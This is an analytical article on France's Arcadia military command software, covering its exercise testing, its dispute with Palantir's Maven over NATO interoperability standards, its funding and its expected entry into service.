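The army tested Arcadia in Dacian Fall, an exercise in Romania, and Orion 26, a large exercise in France. Dacian Fall took place in autumn 2025, a few weeks before the ministry notified the Mistral framework agreement, so at least the first version of Arcadia must have come from another arrangement. Justel did not say when Mistral joined.

The third test was NATO's Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise, or CWIX, in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026. The exercise is mainly meant to find out whether the allies' systems can exchange information. Engineers typically run scripted exchanges. One team might send the position of a friendly battalion, and another would check that its own screen shows the correct unit, place and time. Even if the message arrives intact, the second system might read local time as universal time and display the battalion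 where it was two hours earlier.

Ruitenberg's article appeared two days before CWIX began. The army has not since published a list of the systems Arcadia exchanged data with or a count of the failures. It also has not explained what it tried in Romania and France. Even good results at CWIX would show only that Arcadia can communicate with allied systems, not that it helps a commander.

*« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the ministry presented the software to the press on 29 September. A demonstration can show journalists what the software is supposed to do, but the presenters choose the scenario and know in advance what will appear on the screens.

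There is no public evidence that Arcadia saves a headquarters time or leads to better decisions. The army could test this by giving two similar staffs the same scenario, one with Arcadia and the other with their existing tools. Umpires who did not know which staff had the software would time the orders, count the errors and judge whether the plans would work. The staffs would then swap tools for a second scenario, in case one staff was better than the other. The umpires should also jam some of the radio links and insert false reports, since an enemy would do both.

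The army needs to measure quality as well as speed. A staff that issues its order in four hours instead of six saves two hours, but loses them if its units have to wait for a correction. The army could publish the overall times and error rates without revealing the scenario or how the software works.

### Maven and the dispute over NATO standards

Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing military data with AI. It uses AI to analyse large amounts of battlefield data, helping commanders identify targets and decide faster. It was NATO's first AI-assisted command and control software, and NATO staff began training on it in August 2025.

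Justel questioned whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" when the choice raised problems of digital sovereignty. He also objected that Maven, unlike Arcadia, had not integrated the requirements of NATO's Federated Mission Networking (FMN) standards. Several NATO countries, including France, had raised questions about connecting their systems to Palantir's.

Under FMN, each country keeps its own network and software but follows shared rules for exchanging information. The rules cover matters such as message formats, map data, user identities and security labels. A French headquarters can therefore join a multinational operation without buying the same software as its allies.

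Palantir answered that Maven was "compliant with the principles of FMN" and that it was working with NATO towards official certification. It added that Maven had been shown to comply with two NATO data-security standards, which it called key building blocks of FMN. Martin O'Donnell, a spokesperson for NATO's military headquarters, said Maven was compatible and that countries were free to choose their own systems. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who runs NATO's Maven task force, said it was already integrated with more than ten NATO systems. His team was still working on final FMN certification.

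| In June 2026 | Arcadia | Maven Smart System |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | French ministry with four companies | Palantir |
| Status | Under test | In use at NATO; declaration of full operational capability imminent |
| FMN standards | Designed to comply, according to Justel | Compliant with the principles, according to Palantir; certification unfinished |
| Connections to NATO systems | Not published | More than ten |

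The replies support part of Justel's criticism, because Maven did not yet have full certification. But he overstated the problem if he meant that Maven could not work with other systems. His own claim for Arcadia also needs evidence, since designing software to meet a standard is easier than passing the tests.

The dispute matters to France even if it never buys Maven. French troops may serve under a NATO headquarters that uses it, so Arcadia has to receive that headquarters' orders and send reports back. Palantir said it would welcome integration with Arcadia or any other national system. Britain is developing similar software and is also discussing how to connect it to Maven. A French colonel described the British concept as well established but still missing some technical components.

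France's argument about sovereignty grew stronger eight days after the briefing, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models. The order did not affect Palantir, but it gave European governments a recent example of the risk Justel had in mind. He said European partners had told him they chose Maven because they had no alternative, and would consider a European one.

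### Funding and entry into service

The European Union has not reduced the cost of that alternative. La Lettre reported that Arcadia failed to win European funding in October 2026 because it seemed too French, and that the shortlisted bidders included around ten manufacturers from several countries. The decision applies "for the time being", so France could try again with more foreign partners. Systematic's participation or another army's commitment to use the software would help. France would then probably have to share decisions about the design and the work, which could slow the project down.

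For now France has to fund Arcadia itself. La Lettre describes it as a multi-billion-euro programme, though the ministry has not published a budget. Even €2 billion would be about five times the ministry's planned 2026 spending on all defence AI, a little over €400 million. Funding on that scale would have to be spread over many years or come partly from other equipment budgets.

Lausson reports that Arcadia will not enter service before the end of 2027. By then, NATO staff will have had more than two years to learn Maven and build habits around it. If the three years of Mistral's framework agreement run from notification, it expires in December 2028. A Mistral model inside Arcadia could therefore be in operational use for at most about a year before the ministry needed a renewal or another contract to keep buying new versions.
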